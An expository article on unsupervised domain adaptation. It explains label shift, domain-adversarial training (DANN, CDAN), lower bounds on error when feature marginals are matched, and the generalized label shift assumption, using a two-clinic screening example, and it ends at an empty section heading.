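# Generalized Label Shift in Learned Representations for Domain Adaptation

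## Adapting a classifier to a new population without labels from it

Domain adaptation is the area of machine learning concerned with using a model on data unlike its training data. A classifier learns from labelled examples of one population, the source, and must classify members of another, the target. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the target data have no labels. For example, one hospital may have thousands of chest X-rays without diagnoses, while another has X-rays with diagnoses. People usually use labels from another population because labelling is slow and often needs experts. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gives the examples of training on computer-generated images, which come with labels, instead of photographs, and on film reviews instead of book reviews.

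Labels from one population help classify another only if the two have something in common. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes one such shared property, generalized label shift. Under this assumption, the features a trained network computes for each class have the same distribution in both populations, even though the raw inputs differ and the classes occur at different rates. Generalized label shift relaxes the older label shift assumption, and the paper's methods modify domain-adversarial training, an older procedure.

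### The setting

Each input X has a class Y, one of k, and each population is a joint distribution over pairs (X, Y). Training uses labelled pairs from the source population and unlabelled inputs from the target population. An encoder network g maps an input to a vector Z = g(X), called the representation, and a classifier h predicts the class from it, Ŷ = h(Z). The source error ε_S is the probability that Ŷ differs from Y for a random member of the source, and the target error ε_T is the same probability for the target. The goal is a low ε_T, but held-out data can only be used to estimate ε_S, because the target data has no labels.

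Take an invented screening classifier. One clinic trains it on patients of whom 50% have the disease, and a second clinic uses it on patients of whom 30% do. The class weight w of a class is its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source:

- healthy: 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4
- disease: 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

Weighting each healthy patient from the first clinic by 1.4 and each diseased patient by 0.6 changes that clinic's 50:50 mix of healthy and diseased patients to 70:30, the mix at the second clinic.

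Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients and misses 10% of diseased ones in both clinics. The source error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 15%, and the target error is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 17%. The error rises only because the second clinic has a larger share of healthy patients, whom the classifier gets wrong more often. The second clinic has no diagnoses, so its staff cannot tell that the error is 17% or that 30% of their patients are diseased.

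### Covariate shift and label shift

With no assumption about how the populations are related, the task is impossible in general, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out: the source and the target might not share a single possible input. The two standard assumptions come from the two ways of factoring a joint distribution,

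p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y),

and each of them holds one of the conditional factors fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x), the probability of each class given the input, stays the same. In Lipton and colleagues' medical example, the mix of radiologic findings among a clinic's patients changes, but patients with the same findings are as likely as before to have pneumonia. The usual remedy is to weight each source example by how much more common its input is in the target than in the source, q(x) / p(x), where p and q are the source and target distributions.

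Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same while the class frequencies change. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on X-rays of patients, 0.1% of whom have the disease. In January the unchanged model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but many more people have it. Correcting for label shift takes one weight per class, whereas correcting for covariate shift takes a weight for every possible input. Label shift also requires every class in the target to occur in the source, since reweighting cannot make up for a class with no source examples.

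Suppose cough is the only input, and 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough (the rates are made up). If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 0.8%. If 5% have it, the probability is about 30%. The probability of pneumonia given a cough differs between the two populations, so covariate shift is false, but label shift holds exactly because the rates of coughing with and without pneumonia stay the same. Following an observation by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, Lipton and colleagues say that covariate shift suits problems where the inputs cause the label, while label shift suits those where the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

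Neither assumption helps much when the inputs barely overlap. Tachet des Combes and colleagues cite the transfer from synthetic to real images, where the two input distributions are disjoint. Label shift would require rendered and photographed cars to have the same distribution of pixels, which they do not. Covariate shift might well hold, since a picture of a car shows a car whether it was rendered or photographed, but it doesn't help the learner. No source image can occur in the target, so the weights q(x) / p(x) are zero on all the labelled data.

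A change of scanner raises the same difficulty in medicine. If the second clinic's scanner produces images with different contrast and noise patterns, the same lung gives different pixel values. So p(x | y) changes even though the disease does not, and few images from one scanner could have come from the other.

Another weakness of the covariate shift assumption is that it can hold for the inputs but fail for the features an encoder computes from them. Suppose patients with finding A always have the disease, patients with finding B never do, and the encoder maps both findings to the same Z. If A is more common in the source population and B is more common in the target, most patients with that Z have the disease in the source but are healthy in the target.

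The remaining option is to look for agreement between the populations in the network's internal representations. Tachet des Combes and colleagues illustrate this with two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The images differ pixel by pixel, but the contour of a 7 may look roughly alike in both, so an encoder that extracted contours would give the two collections similar representations.

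### Two measures of distance between distributions

Saying that features "agree" calls for a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For the class frequencies of the screening clinics there are only two outcomes. The source gives healthy and diseased 0.5 each, the target gives them 0.7 and 0.3, and the total variation is 0.2. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. (Some bounds use the L1 distance instead, the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. Here it is 0.4, twice the total variation.)

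The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. In the example the midpoint is 0.6 healthy and 0.4 diseased. For each distribution, take the logarithm of its probability for an outcome divided by the midpoint's probability, and average this over the outcomes as that distribution produces them:

- source: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204
- target: 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216

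The mean of the two, about 0.021, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that do not overlap. Total variation is at most the square root of eight times the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so it approaches 0 whenever the divergence does. In the example, this bound is 0.41, about double the actual total variation.

### Domain-adversarial training

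The domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, of Ganin and colleagues looks for a representation whose distribution over the whole source, all classes mixed, equals its distribution over the whole target. This distribution of Z over a population is the feature marginal. DANN adds a third network to the encoder and the classifier: a discriminator d, which takes a feature vector z and returns the probability that it came from the source. Training uses two losses:

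L_C = average over source examples of −log(probability that h gives the correct class)

L_DA = − average over source of log d(g(x)) − average over target of log(1 − d(g(x)))

L_C is small when the classifier labels source examples correctly, and L_DA is small when the discriminator correctly tells whether features come from the source or the target. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The encoder computes features for a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs.
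2. The classifier predicts classes for the source features, which gives L_C, and the discriminator predicts the origin of all the features, which gives L_DA.
3. The classifier's parameters move so as to minimise L_C. The target batch plays no part in this, having no labels.
4. The discriminator's parameters move so as to minimise L_DA.
5. The encoder's parameters move so as to minimise L_C and maximise L_DA, that is, to minimise L_C − λ · L_DA, where the number λ sets how much the second aim counts.

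The encoder and the discriminator thus push L_DA in opposite directions, which makes the method adversarial. Ganin and colleagues carry out the whole round with backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each parameter affects a loss, by putting a "gradient reversal layer" between the two networks. The layer passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on its way back. An earlier paper on the same technique, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), builds λ into the layer, which then multiplies the gradient by −λ.

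If a feature value z has probability p(z) in the source and q(z) in the target, the best possible discriminator outputs p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)). Its loss, L_DA, is ln 4 minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two feature marginals, so an encoder that raises this loss lowers the divergence. When the marginals match exactly, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and L_DA is ln 4, about 1.386.

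In the screening clinic example, suppose the encoder outputs only a verdict, healthy or diseased, and is always correct. The best discriminator then gives "healthy" a 0.42 probability of coming from the source and "diseased" 0.625, for a loss of about 1.344. This is slightly better than guessing, and DANN's objective rewards the encoder for closing that gap, even if that means misclassifying patients.

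Ganin and colleagues justify the method by a theorem of Shai Ben-David and colleagues. With high probability, the target error is at most the sum of four quantities:

- the source error on the training sample
- a measure of how well classifiers of a given family can tell the two populations apart
- terms that shrink as the samples grow
- a constant β, at least as large as the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach

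DANN tries to reduce the first two terms. The theorem is informative only if β is small, and measuring β requires target labels. Learning a new representation can also change β, and neither of DANN's losses keeps it small.

Ganin and colleagues' simplest test used two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class, as the source. The target was a new, unlabeled sample of the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source crescents but misclassified part of the target, while DANN classified every point in both correctly. The two classes were equally common in both populations, so the test did not cover changes in class frequencies.

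### Giving the discriminator the predictions as well

DANN's discriminator receives features with no indication of class. In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) warn that features from a problem with many classes tend to form many clusters, and that adversarial training can match only some of them or match a cluster to the wrong one. Their conditional domain adversarial network, CDAN, keeps DANN's adversarial training but changes the discriminator's input to the feature vector multiplied by each predicted class probability in turn, with the results joined into one vector.

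If a patient's features are (2, −1) and the classifier gives healthy 0.9 and disease 0.1, the discriminator receives the features multiplied by each probability, (1.8, −0.9, 0.2, −0.1). The first two numbers are the healthy block and the last two are the disease block. Long and colleagues argue against appending the predictions to the features instead, which would give (2, −1, 0.9, 0.1). Averaged over a population, the appended vector gives the mean feature and the mean prediction separately, and so loses which features went with which class. The multiplied vector gives a mean feature per class if the predictions are right, except that each mean is multiplied by the frequency of the class. Their formula drops this factor, which matters when the frequencies differ between populations. Appending also did poorly in their experiments. *IDAL* (2025), a method for natural images, uses the same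 kind of discriminator and repeats the argument against appending.

Multiplying the features by the predicted class probabilities, as CDAN does, adds no information. The probabilities sum to one, so summing the products over the classes gives back the original features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use this to prove that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same on the features as on the products, so a perfect discriminator would gain nothing from CDAN's input. Any benefit must come from making the comparison easier for a discriminator of limited size and training.

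Long and colleagues add two refinements. The first replaces the full product of features and predictions with a shorter one when it would have more than 4,096 entries (500 features and 10 classes give 5,000). Fixed random matrices project the features and the predictions to the same length, and the method multiplies the results entry by entry, which keeps the inner products between examples correct on average. The second gives confident predictions more weight. Each example gets the weight 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of its predicted probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. A certain prediction has weight 2, and an even split between two classes has weight 1.5.

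They tested the method on photographs and drawings of everyday objects, starting from the same pretrained network, ResNet-50. The figures are percentage accuracy on the target, averaged over all transfer tasks in each benchmark.

| Method | Office-31 (31 classes) | ImageCLEF-DA (12 classes) | Office-Home (65 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.1 | 80.7 | 46.1 |
| DANN | 82.2 | 85.0 | 57.6 |
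| CDAN | 86.6 | 87.1 | 63.8 |
| CDAN with entropy weights | 87.7 | 87.7 | 65.8 |

CDAN's lead over DANN is widest on Office-Home, which has the most classes, and this fits the argument about clusters. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Long and colleagues copied competing methods' results from the original papers wherever the test protocol matched. On handwritten and street-number digits, plain CDAN averaged 93.1%, slightly below the 94.2% of CyCADA, which redraws source images in the style of the target.

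All of these gains come from benchmarks whose domains have similar class frequencies. Tachet des Combes and colleagues computed Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.0095 to 0.021 between the class frequencies of the three image collections in Office-31, at most about the divergence between the two screening clinics. They caution that the divergence in real applications is unknown and may well be larger, since benchmark makers often balance the classes on purpose.

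## Why matching all features fails when class frequencies differ

When DANN matches the marginal feature distributions of the source and target domains, the classifier predicts each class at the same rate in both. If the true class frequencies differ between the domains, it must therefore make errors in at least one of them.

In the screening example, 50% of the first clinic's patients and 30% of the second clinic's have the disease. Suppose training succeeds, so that the two feature marginals are identical and the classifier makes no errors at the first clinic. It then flags 50% of the patients there. Its predictions depend only on Z, which has the same distribution at both clinics, so it also flags 50% of patients at the second clinic. Only 30% of them have the disease, so at least 20 of every 100 patients there are healthy but flagged. An encoder that kept healthy and diseased patients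 apart at both clinics, and left the marginals different, would allow a classifier with no errors at either clinic.

Matching alone could put the errors at either clinic. If the encoder gave 20 of every 50 diseased patients at the first clinic the same features as healthy patients, the classifier could flag 30% of patients at both clinics and be right about everyone at the second. But L_C penalises errors at the first clinic, the only one with labels, so training pushes the errors to the second, where they can't be measured.

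### The lower bound

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that also covers imperfect matches and imperfect classifiers. Write D(Y) for the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target class frequencies, and D(Z) for the divergence between the two feature marginals. If D(Y) is at least as large as D(Z), then

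ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · (√D(Y) − √D(Z))²

Adversarial training reduces D(Z), the distance between the source and target feature distributions, but it can't change D(Y), the distance between the two domains' class frequencies. When D(Z) is smaller than D(Y), matching the features more closely therefore raises the lower bound on the combined source and target error. Collecting more data doesn't loosen this bound, because it applies to whole populations rather than samples. If D(Z) is larger than D(Y), the bound guarantees nothing.

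Zhao and colleagues proved this for two classes, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended it to any number of classes and to CDAN. The proof has three steps.

1. **Predictions differ no more than features.** The same classifier h turns features into predictions in both populations. Anyone who could tell the populations apart from the predictions could do so from the features, by running h first. So the divergence between the source and target predictions is at most D(Z).
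2. **The error limits the gap between predicted and true class frequencies.** Each misclassified example takes one from the count of its true class and adds one to the count of another, so the L1 distance between the true and predicted frequencies is at most twice the error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most half the L1 distance, and hence at most the error.
3. **The triangle inequality joins the two.** The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a true distance, so the direct route from the source class frequencies to the target ones is no longer than a detour through the source predictions and the target predictions: √D(Y) ≤ √ε_S + √D(Z) + √ε_T. Moving √D(Z) to the left, squaring, and using (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) gives the bound.

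The classifier from the first section shows why step 2 is only an inequality. It flags 20% of healthy patients and misses 10% of diseased ones. At the first clinic, where 50% of patients are diseased, it therefore flags 55%. These two frequencies differ by 5 points although the error is 15%, because the misses cancel some of the false alarms.

CDAN's discriminator receives the outer product of the features and the predictions. If the classifier gives one class all the probability, only that class's block of the product is non-zero, and its position identifies the prediction. Step 1 therefore still holds when the product replaces the features. It holds for any discriminator input from which the prediction can be computed, so the bound still applies if more of the network's layers are added to the input. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the bound also applies with separate source and target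 encoders, since step 1 needs only a shared classifier.

The bound also applies to β, the constant in Ganin and colleagues' theorem, which is at least the lowest combined error that any one classifier can achieve on the two domains. For the two clinics, that error is at least 20% when the features match exactly, even if some classifier of the raw inputs makes no errors.

### How loose the bound is

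For the clinics, D(Y) is 0.021, and an exact match makes D(Z) zero. The theorem then guarantees a combined error of at least about 1.1%, while the true minimum is 20%. Zhao and colleagues take the divergence to be at most 1, which implies base-2 logarithms and raises the guarantee to 1.5%.

Most of the loss comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for small shifts shrinks with the square of the shift. If 40% of the second clinic's patients had the disease, the true minimum would fall from 20% to 10%, but the guarantee would fall from 1% to 0.25%. The three steps also work with total variation, which is a distance without any square root, and they then give

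ε_S + ε_T ≥ TV(Y) − TV(Z),

where TV(Y) and TV(Z) are the total variations between the class frequencies and between the feature marginals. This recovers the full 20%. It also puts a price on partial matching: an encoder that brings the total variation between the clinics' features down to 0.1 forces a combined error of at least 10%. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, prove the case of two classes, an exact match and no source error: the target error is at least the difference in the frequency of either class.

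Matching features can fail even when the lower bound on error is zero. Zhao and colleagues construct two populations with equal class frequencies in which matching the features exactly swaps the classes, so the errors on the two populations always add up to 100%. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on transfer from simulation to the real world, lists swapped classes and unequal class frequencies as separate limits of matching marginals. The bound accounts only for unequal frequencies.

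### What trained networks do

Wu and colleagues ran a small test with two Gaussian clouds of points, one per class, in both the source and the target. Each class's source and target clouds overlapped slightly. The classes were split 50:50 in the source and 10:90 in the target, so in theory, matching the feature distributions exactly with no source error would limit target accuracy to 60%. DANN reached 59.1%, while a network with no adaptation reached 89.4%. When the target classes were also balanced, DANN and every other adaptation method they tried exceeded 99%.

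Tachet des Combes and colleagues looked at which classes are harmed. They adapted from USPS digits to MNIST, keeping only 30% of the USPS images of the digits 0 to 4.

| True digit | Class weight | Correct, no adaptation (%) | Correct, DANN (%) | DANN's most common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 92.9 | 95.8 | 6 (2.3%) |
| 1 | 1.61 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 8 (16.4%) |
| 2 | 1.96 | 93.3 | 89.8 | 7 (3.7%) |
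| 3 | 2.24 | 68.5 | 63.3 | 5 (26.3%) |
| 4 | 2.16 | 97.2 | 78.2 | 9 (18.4%) |
| 5 | 0.70 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 8 (6.0%) |
| 6 | 0.64 | 69.1 | 91.7 | 5 (4.6%) |
| 7 | 0.70 | 73.5 | 94.1 | 9 (2.1%) |
| 8 | 0.78 | 64.4 | 95.2 | 5 (2.1%) |
| 9 | 0.66 | 17.6 | 92.4 | 5 (3.7%) |

DANN raised the overall accuracy from 74.5% to 86.7%, but it made the network worse at classifying 1, 2, 3 and 4, the four digits with the largest class weights. The large confusions go from digits that are more common in the target to digits that are more common in the source. With DANN, the network classified 26% of 3s as 5s but only 0.04% of 5s as 3s. It already misclassified 20% of 3s as 5s without adaptation, so DANN caused only a small part of that confusion. DANN caused almost all of the other two large confusions, 4s classified as 9s and 1s classified as 8s, which affected only 0.4% of 4s and 2.3% of 1s without adaptation.

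If the ten digits were equally common in MNIST, which is roughly true, DANN would label 6.4% of the images as 3. This is between the true 10% and the 4.5% that the class weight implies for the source, so the features were only partly matched. The class weights imply a total variation of a little over 0.2 between the source and target class frequencies, so an exact match with no source error would have produced a higher target error than DANN's 13.3%.

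More training brings the features closer to an exact match, and DANN's accuracy on the subsampled digits peaks after a few passes through the data and then falls. For this reason, Tachet des Combes and colleagues compare methods by their best test accuracy at any point in training. This overstates how well DANN would do in practice, because choosing that point requires target labels, which a real user would not have.

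Zhao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall without subsampling on four transfer tasks among MNIST, USPS and SVHN (a collection of street numbers). Target accuracy climbed within ten iterations and then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), the decline was clearer where the class frequencies differed more. Differences in class frequency probably aren't the whole explanation, though, because the divergence between the class frequencies of MNIST and USPS is only 0.0066, under a third of that between the two clinics.

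The damage extends beyond digits. Tachet des Combes and colleagues cut the first half of the source classes to 30% of their original size on three other benchmarks. DANN's advantage over no adaptation fell from 13.5 points to 3.8 on VisDA (which goes from rendered to real images), from 4.9 to 0.5 on Office-31, and from 3.2 to 0.5 on Office-Home. Weighting the source classes recovers much of the loss.

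### Asking for less than an exact match

Zhao and colleagues credit earlier papers led by Kun Zhang (2013) and Mingming Gong (2016) with correcting changes in the class frequencies and in the inputs within each class at once, provided the changes within classes follow a known parametric family. These methods require someone to write down how each class changes, which is hard to imagine doing for the difference between rendered and photographed cars.

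Wu and colleagues keep adversarial training but replace the exact match with a cap, so that the target density at every feature value z may be at most c times the source density. (They write c as 1 + β, where β is unrelated to the one above.) The target may not have features that are absent from the source, though the source may have features that are rare in the target. For the clinics, a cap of 1.4 is enough, because an encoder that separates the classes perfectly has a density ratio equal to the class weight, which is 1.4 on healthy patients and 0.6 on diseased ones. This encoder satisfies the cap, so the adversarial loss does not penalize it. In general, c must be at least the largest class weight for such an encoder to satisfy the cap.

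Wu and colleagues derive several training losses from this idea. One modifies the usual adversarial loss by keeping only the fraction 1/c of source examples in each batch that the discriminator rates most similar to the target. With c = 1.4, that is about 71 of every 100 source patients. If the discriminator ranks the patients perfectly, these are all 50 healthy patients and 21 of the 50 diseased ones, which is about the second clinic's 70:30 mix. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure has no strict justification on small batches, though it worked in their experiments. Another loss modifies the Jensen-Shannon divergence so that it is zero whenever the density ratio stays under the cap.

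The cap constrains the features less than an exact match does. With c = 1.4, the classifier may flag anywhere from 30% to 70% of the second clinic's patients, and the loss is no lower at the correct 30%. With c = 2, the encoder could give every target patient the features of a healthy one. A cap that is too low forces errors again, so choosing a good one requires some idea of the target class frequencies.

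The cap also leaves open whether each target class lands on the right source class. Wu and colleagues add assumptions to guarantee this, in the case of two classes. The encoder must not stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, the source classes must lie apart in feature space, and a chain of small steps through inputs of the same class must link each target input to one that the source also covers. No step in the chain is then long enough to cross the gap between the classes. Their example is a source of small and medium cats and dogs and a target of medium and large ones. The resulting bound on target error is

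ε_T ≤ c · ε_S + 3δ₁ + 2c · δ₂ + δ₃,

where δ₁ is the share of the target that breaks the cap, δ₂ the share of the source outside the well-separated regions, and δ₃ the share of the target that no chain reaches. When the two populations have no inputs in common, as with rendered and real images, no chain reaches the source and the bound is empty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

They also tested the losses on digits, with all ten in equal proportions in the source and either five or all ten in the target. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target. For the relaxed losses, it gives the range over caps of 2, 3 and 5, which are all high enough here because the largest class weight is about 2.

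| Source → target, digits in target | No adaptation | DANN | Capped divergence | Keeping the most target-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS, 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 71.6–75.9 | 71.6–81.0 |
| MNIST → USPS, 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 61.9–67.5 | 48.7–60.8 |
| MNIST → USPS, all | 66.7 | 78.5 | 72.3–73.7 | 81.0–82.0 |
| USPS → MNIST, 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 77.6–86.6 | 68.2–83.5 |
| USPS → MNIST, 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 34.7–41.7 | 36.1–45.4 |
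| USPS → MNIST, all | 49.4 | 81.9 | 58.5–75.4 | 75.6–78.8 |

With half the digits missing, matching the features exactly limits accuracy to about 50%, and DANN did worse than no adaptation in three of the four cases. The relaxed losses nearly always beat DANN in these cases, but they did not always beat the network without adaptation. When all ten digits were present, Wu and colleagues call their results comparable to DANN's, but this overstates how well the capped divergence did, since it scored 6 to 23 points below DANN from USPS to MNIST.

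Other researchers weighted source examples during adversarial training, mostly for targets that contain only some of the source classes. Wu and colleagues object that a scheme by Zhangjie Cao and others assumes a good classifier, which the training is supposed to produce. Tachet des Combes and colleagues criticise another scheme for weighting each feature value instead of each class, which requires a lot of computation and a lot of data to estimate the weights.

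## The generalized label shift assumption and the error bounds it gives

When class frequencies differ, matching the feature marginals exactly forces errors, while Wu and colleagues' cap leaves the classifier free to flag far too many patients or far too few. Tachet des Combes and colleagues require a match within each class instead. A representation Z = g(X) satisfies generalized label shift (GLS) if

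p(z | y) = q(z | y) for every class y,

where p is the distribution in the source and q the distribution in the target.

For the two clinics, GLS means that diseased patients have the same distribution of features at both, and so do healthy patients. GLS doesn't restrict the class frequencies, which can stay at 50:50 at the first clinic and 70:30 at the second. Each clinic's feature marginal is then a mixture of the same two distributions in different proportions.

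Whether GLS holds depends on both the encoder and the pair of populations, so one encoder can satisfy it while another fails on the same data. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that separate encoders for source and target can help. In their digits example, one contour extractor would process MNIST and another USPS.

### Representations that satisfy GLS for free

If the encoder is the identity map, then Z is X and GLS is ordinary label shift. Whenever label shift holds for the inputs, GLS holds for every encoder, because applying the same function to identical distributions gives identical distributions. For the same reason, dropping or rounding features never breaks GLS, but adding a feature can. For example, the distribution of opacity in diseased lungs might be the same on both clinics' scanners, and likewise for healthy lungs, while one scanner produces noisier images. Opacity alone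 then satisfies GLS, but opacity together with the noise level does not.

An encoder can also discard everything by mapping every patient to the same Z. Each class then has the same distribution of Z in both populations, so GLS is achievable for any pair of populations, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues note. But with the same Z for everyone, a classifier must make the same prediction for every patient. If it calls everyone healthy, it is wrong about 50% of patients at the first clinic and 30% at the second.

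The last case is a perfect labelling function. Suppose the input determines the class, so that Y = h*(X) in both populations for some function h*. If h* is the encoder, it maps every diseased patient to "diseased" and every healthy patient to "healthy" at both clinics, so GLS holds and the classifier makes no errors. Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider this arguably the most important property of GLS, because exact matching of the marginals rules out h* when 50% of patients are diseased at one clinic and 30% at the other.

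Such a function exists unless some input belongs to different classes in the two populations. Rendered and photographed cars, for example, have no images in common, so a correct labelling of the renderings and a correct labelling of the photographs together form a single function h*. But h* cannot be identified from the source labels alone, because an encoder that labels every rendering correctly and mistakes photographed cars for trucks fits them equally well.

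The existence of some GLS representation is uninformative by itself, because a useless one always exists and a perfect one exists whenever the inputs determine the classes in the same way in both domains. GLS is a substantive assumption only when applied to a particular encoder whose features also separate the classes.

When the inputs do not determine the class, there may be no useful GLS representation. Suppose again that cough is the only input. In this invented example, 10% of patients without pneumonia cough at each clinic, while 80% of pneumonia patients cough at the first clinic and 60% at the second. Any encoder that distinguishes patients who cough from those who don't gives pneumonia patients different feature distributions at the two clinics, so only a constant encoder satisfies GLS.

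### Earlier versions of the assumption

Before GLS had its name, Kun Zhang, Bernhard Schölkopf and others, in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), distinguished three situations:

- **target shift**, another name for label shift, in which only the class frequencies change
- **conditional shift**, in which the class frequencies stay fixed and the inputs within each class change
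- **generalized target shift**, in which both change

The 2013 method assumes that, within a class, each feature changes by a location-scale transformation, meaning a constant shift and a constant scaling. For example, a scanner might make all images of diseased lungs brighter by the same amount and raise their contrast by the same factor.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, object that many features are very noisy or match badly even after such a transformation. They instead look for "conditional invariant components", a linear projection of the input, WᵀX, whose distribution within each class is the same in both populations. This is GLS with a linear encoder, proposed four years before GLS was named.

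They restrict the method to problems where the class causes the input. They argue that in such problems the class frequencies and the distribution of inputs within each class change independently of each other, whereas p(x) and p(y | x) usually change together. Unlabelled target inputs then carry information about how p(y | x) has changed. If the input causes the class, p(x) carries no information about p(y | x), so unlabelled data can hardly correct for a change in p(y | x).

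Gong and colleagues have no target labels, so they cannot compare the classes directly. Instead, they give each source class a trial weight and compare the weighted source marginal of WᵀX with the target marginal. They measure the distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average values of a large family of functions in the two populations. With the kernel they use, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The optimiser alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting W. The objective also includes a penalty, computed from source data alone, for projections that lose information about the class.

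A second version of the method also allows a location-scale change within each class, with a penalty that keeps the change small. Gong and colleagues added this version because there may be too few strictly invariant components, or they may predict the class poorly.

The paper also calls a transformation "trivial" if the distributions of its output for the different classes are linearly dependent, and a method of this kind must avoid such transformations. With two classes, this means that both have the same distribution, as they do under a constant map. With three or more, it can happen even when every class has a different distribution. Suppose the feature distribution for colds is an equal mixture of those for flu and pneumonia. A population in which everyone has a cold then has the same feature marginal as one that is half flu and half pneumonia, so the marginal does not determine the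 class frequencies.

Gong and colleagues prove that the class weights are correct and the features match within each class if the projection is not trivial and the weighted source marginal equals the target marginal. The theorem also needs a condition on how the classes change, which rules out cases such as healthy and diseased patients swapping features between the clinics. Checking this condition requires target labels.

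For two classes, the paper also bounds how far apart the joint distributions of features and classes can be when the marginals match imperfectly. For each class y, let u_y be its contribution to the weighted source marginal minus its contribution to the target marginal, as a vector in the space that the maximum mean discrepancy uses. The difference between the marginals is u₀ + u₁, and J is its squared length. If the angle θ between u₀ and u₁ is at most 90 degrees, the squared distance between the joint distributions is at most J. If θ is larger, u₀ and u₁ partly cancel in the marginals, and the bound becomes 2J / sin²θ. This is about 66 times J at 170 degrees, and there is no bound at 180. Like the condition in the theorem, θ depends on the target classes, so it can't be determined from unlabelled data.

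Li, Murias and colleagues, in *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, later estimated the target's class proportions while training an adversarial neural network to learn an invariant representation. Tachet des Combes and colleagues then stated GLS for arbitrary encoders and derived error bounds from it. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, describes GLS as label shift that appears after a representation map and extends the analysis to numerical labels. Tasche also shows that GLS implies a condition called factorizable joint shift if the representation keeps all the information about the label.

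### A bound on the joint error under GLS

For each class j, let e_j be the share of that class's source members that the classifier gets wrong. The worst-class error is the largest e_j. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call it the balanced error rate, a name that elsewhere usually means the average of the e_j. They prove that if Z satisfies GLS, every classifier h that takes Z as its input obeys

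ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 · (worst-class error).

If a screening classifier wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients and misses 20% of diseased ones at the first clinic, its worst-class error there is 20%.

1. **Each class has the same error rate in both populations.** Predictions depend only on Z, and Z has the same distribution within each class in both populations. So the classifier also flags 5% of healthy patients and misses 20% of diseased ones at the second clinic.
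2. **The overall error is an average of the class error rates.** If p_j and q_j are the frequencies of class j in the source and the target, then ε_S + ε_T = Σ (p_j + q_j) · e_j. For the clinics this is 1.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%, made up of a source error of 12.5% and a target error of 9.5%.
3. **No class error rate exceeds the worst one.** The frequencies p_j and q_j sum to 2 over all classes, so the total is at most twice the worst-class error, which is 40% here.

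Equality holds when all classes have the same error rate. The first two steps also show that neither error can exceed the worst-class error, so the second clinic's staff could rely on a target error of at most 20% without knowing how many of their patients are diseased.

Zhao and colleagues' lower bound is compatible with this result, because GLS does not require the marginals of Z to be equal. If Z is this classifier's prediction, 42.5% of patients at the first clinic and 27.5% at the second are predicted to be diseased. The total variation distance is 0.15 between these marginals and 0.2 between the class frequencies, so the total variation form of the lower bound gives 5%. The actual sum of the two clinics' errors is 22%, well above that bound. Both clinics' errors fall to zero as the worst-class error does.

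Even under GLS, a low source error does not guarantee a low target error if the worst-class error is high. In the August pneumonia data, 0.1% of patients are ill. With a constant encoder and a classifier that labels everyone healthy, GLS holds and the source error is 0.1%, but the worst-class error is 100%. If 5% of patients had pneumonia in January, the target error would be 5%, fifty times the source error.

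The average of the class error rates is not enough for the bound either. For the screening classifier, this average is 12.5%. If 90% of the second clinic's patients were diseased, the target error would be 18.5% and the sum of the source and target errors would be 31%, which is more than twice the average.

Even under GLS, the classifier trained on the source may not be the best one for the target. The classifier has the same class error rates at both clinics, but a patient it flags has a 94% chance of being diseased at the first clinic and an 87% chance at the second, where the disease is rarer. So for a borderline feature value, the better prediction may be "diseased" at the first clinic and "healthy" at the second.

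### A bound on the error gap without GLS

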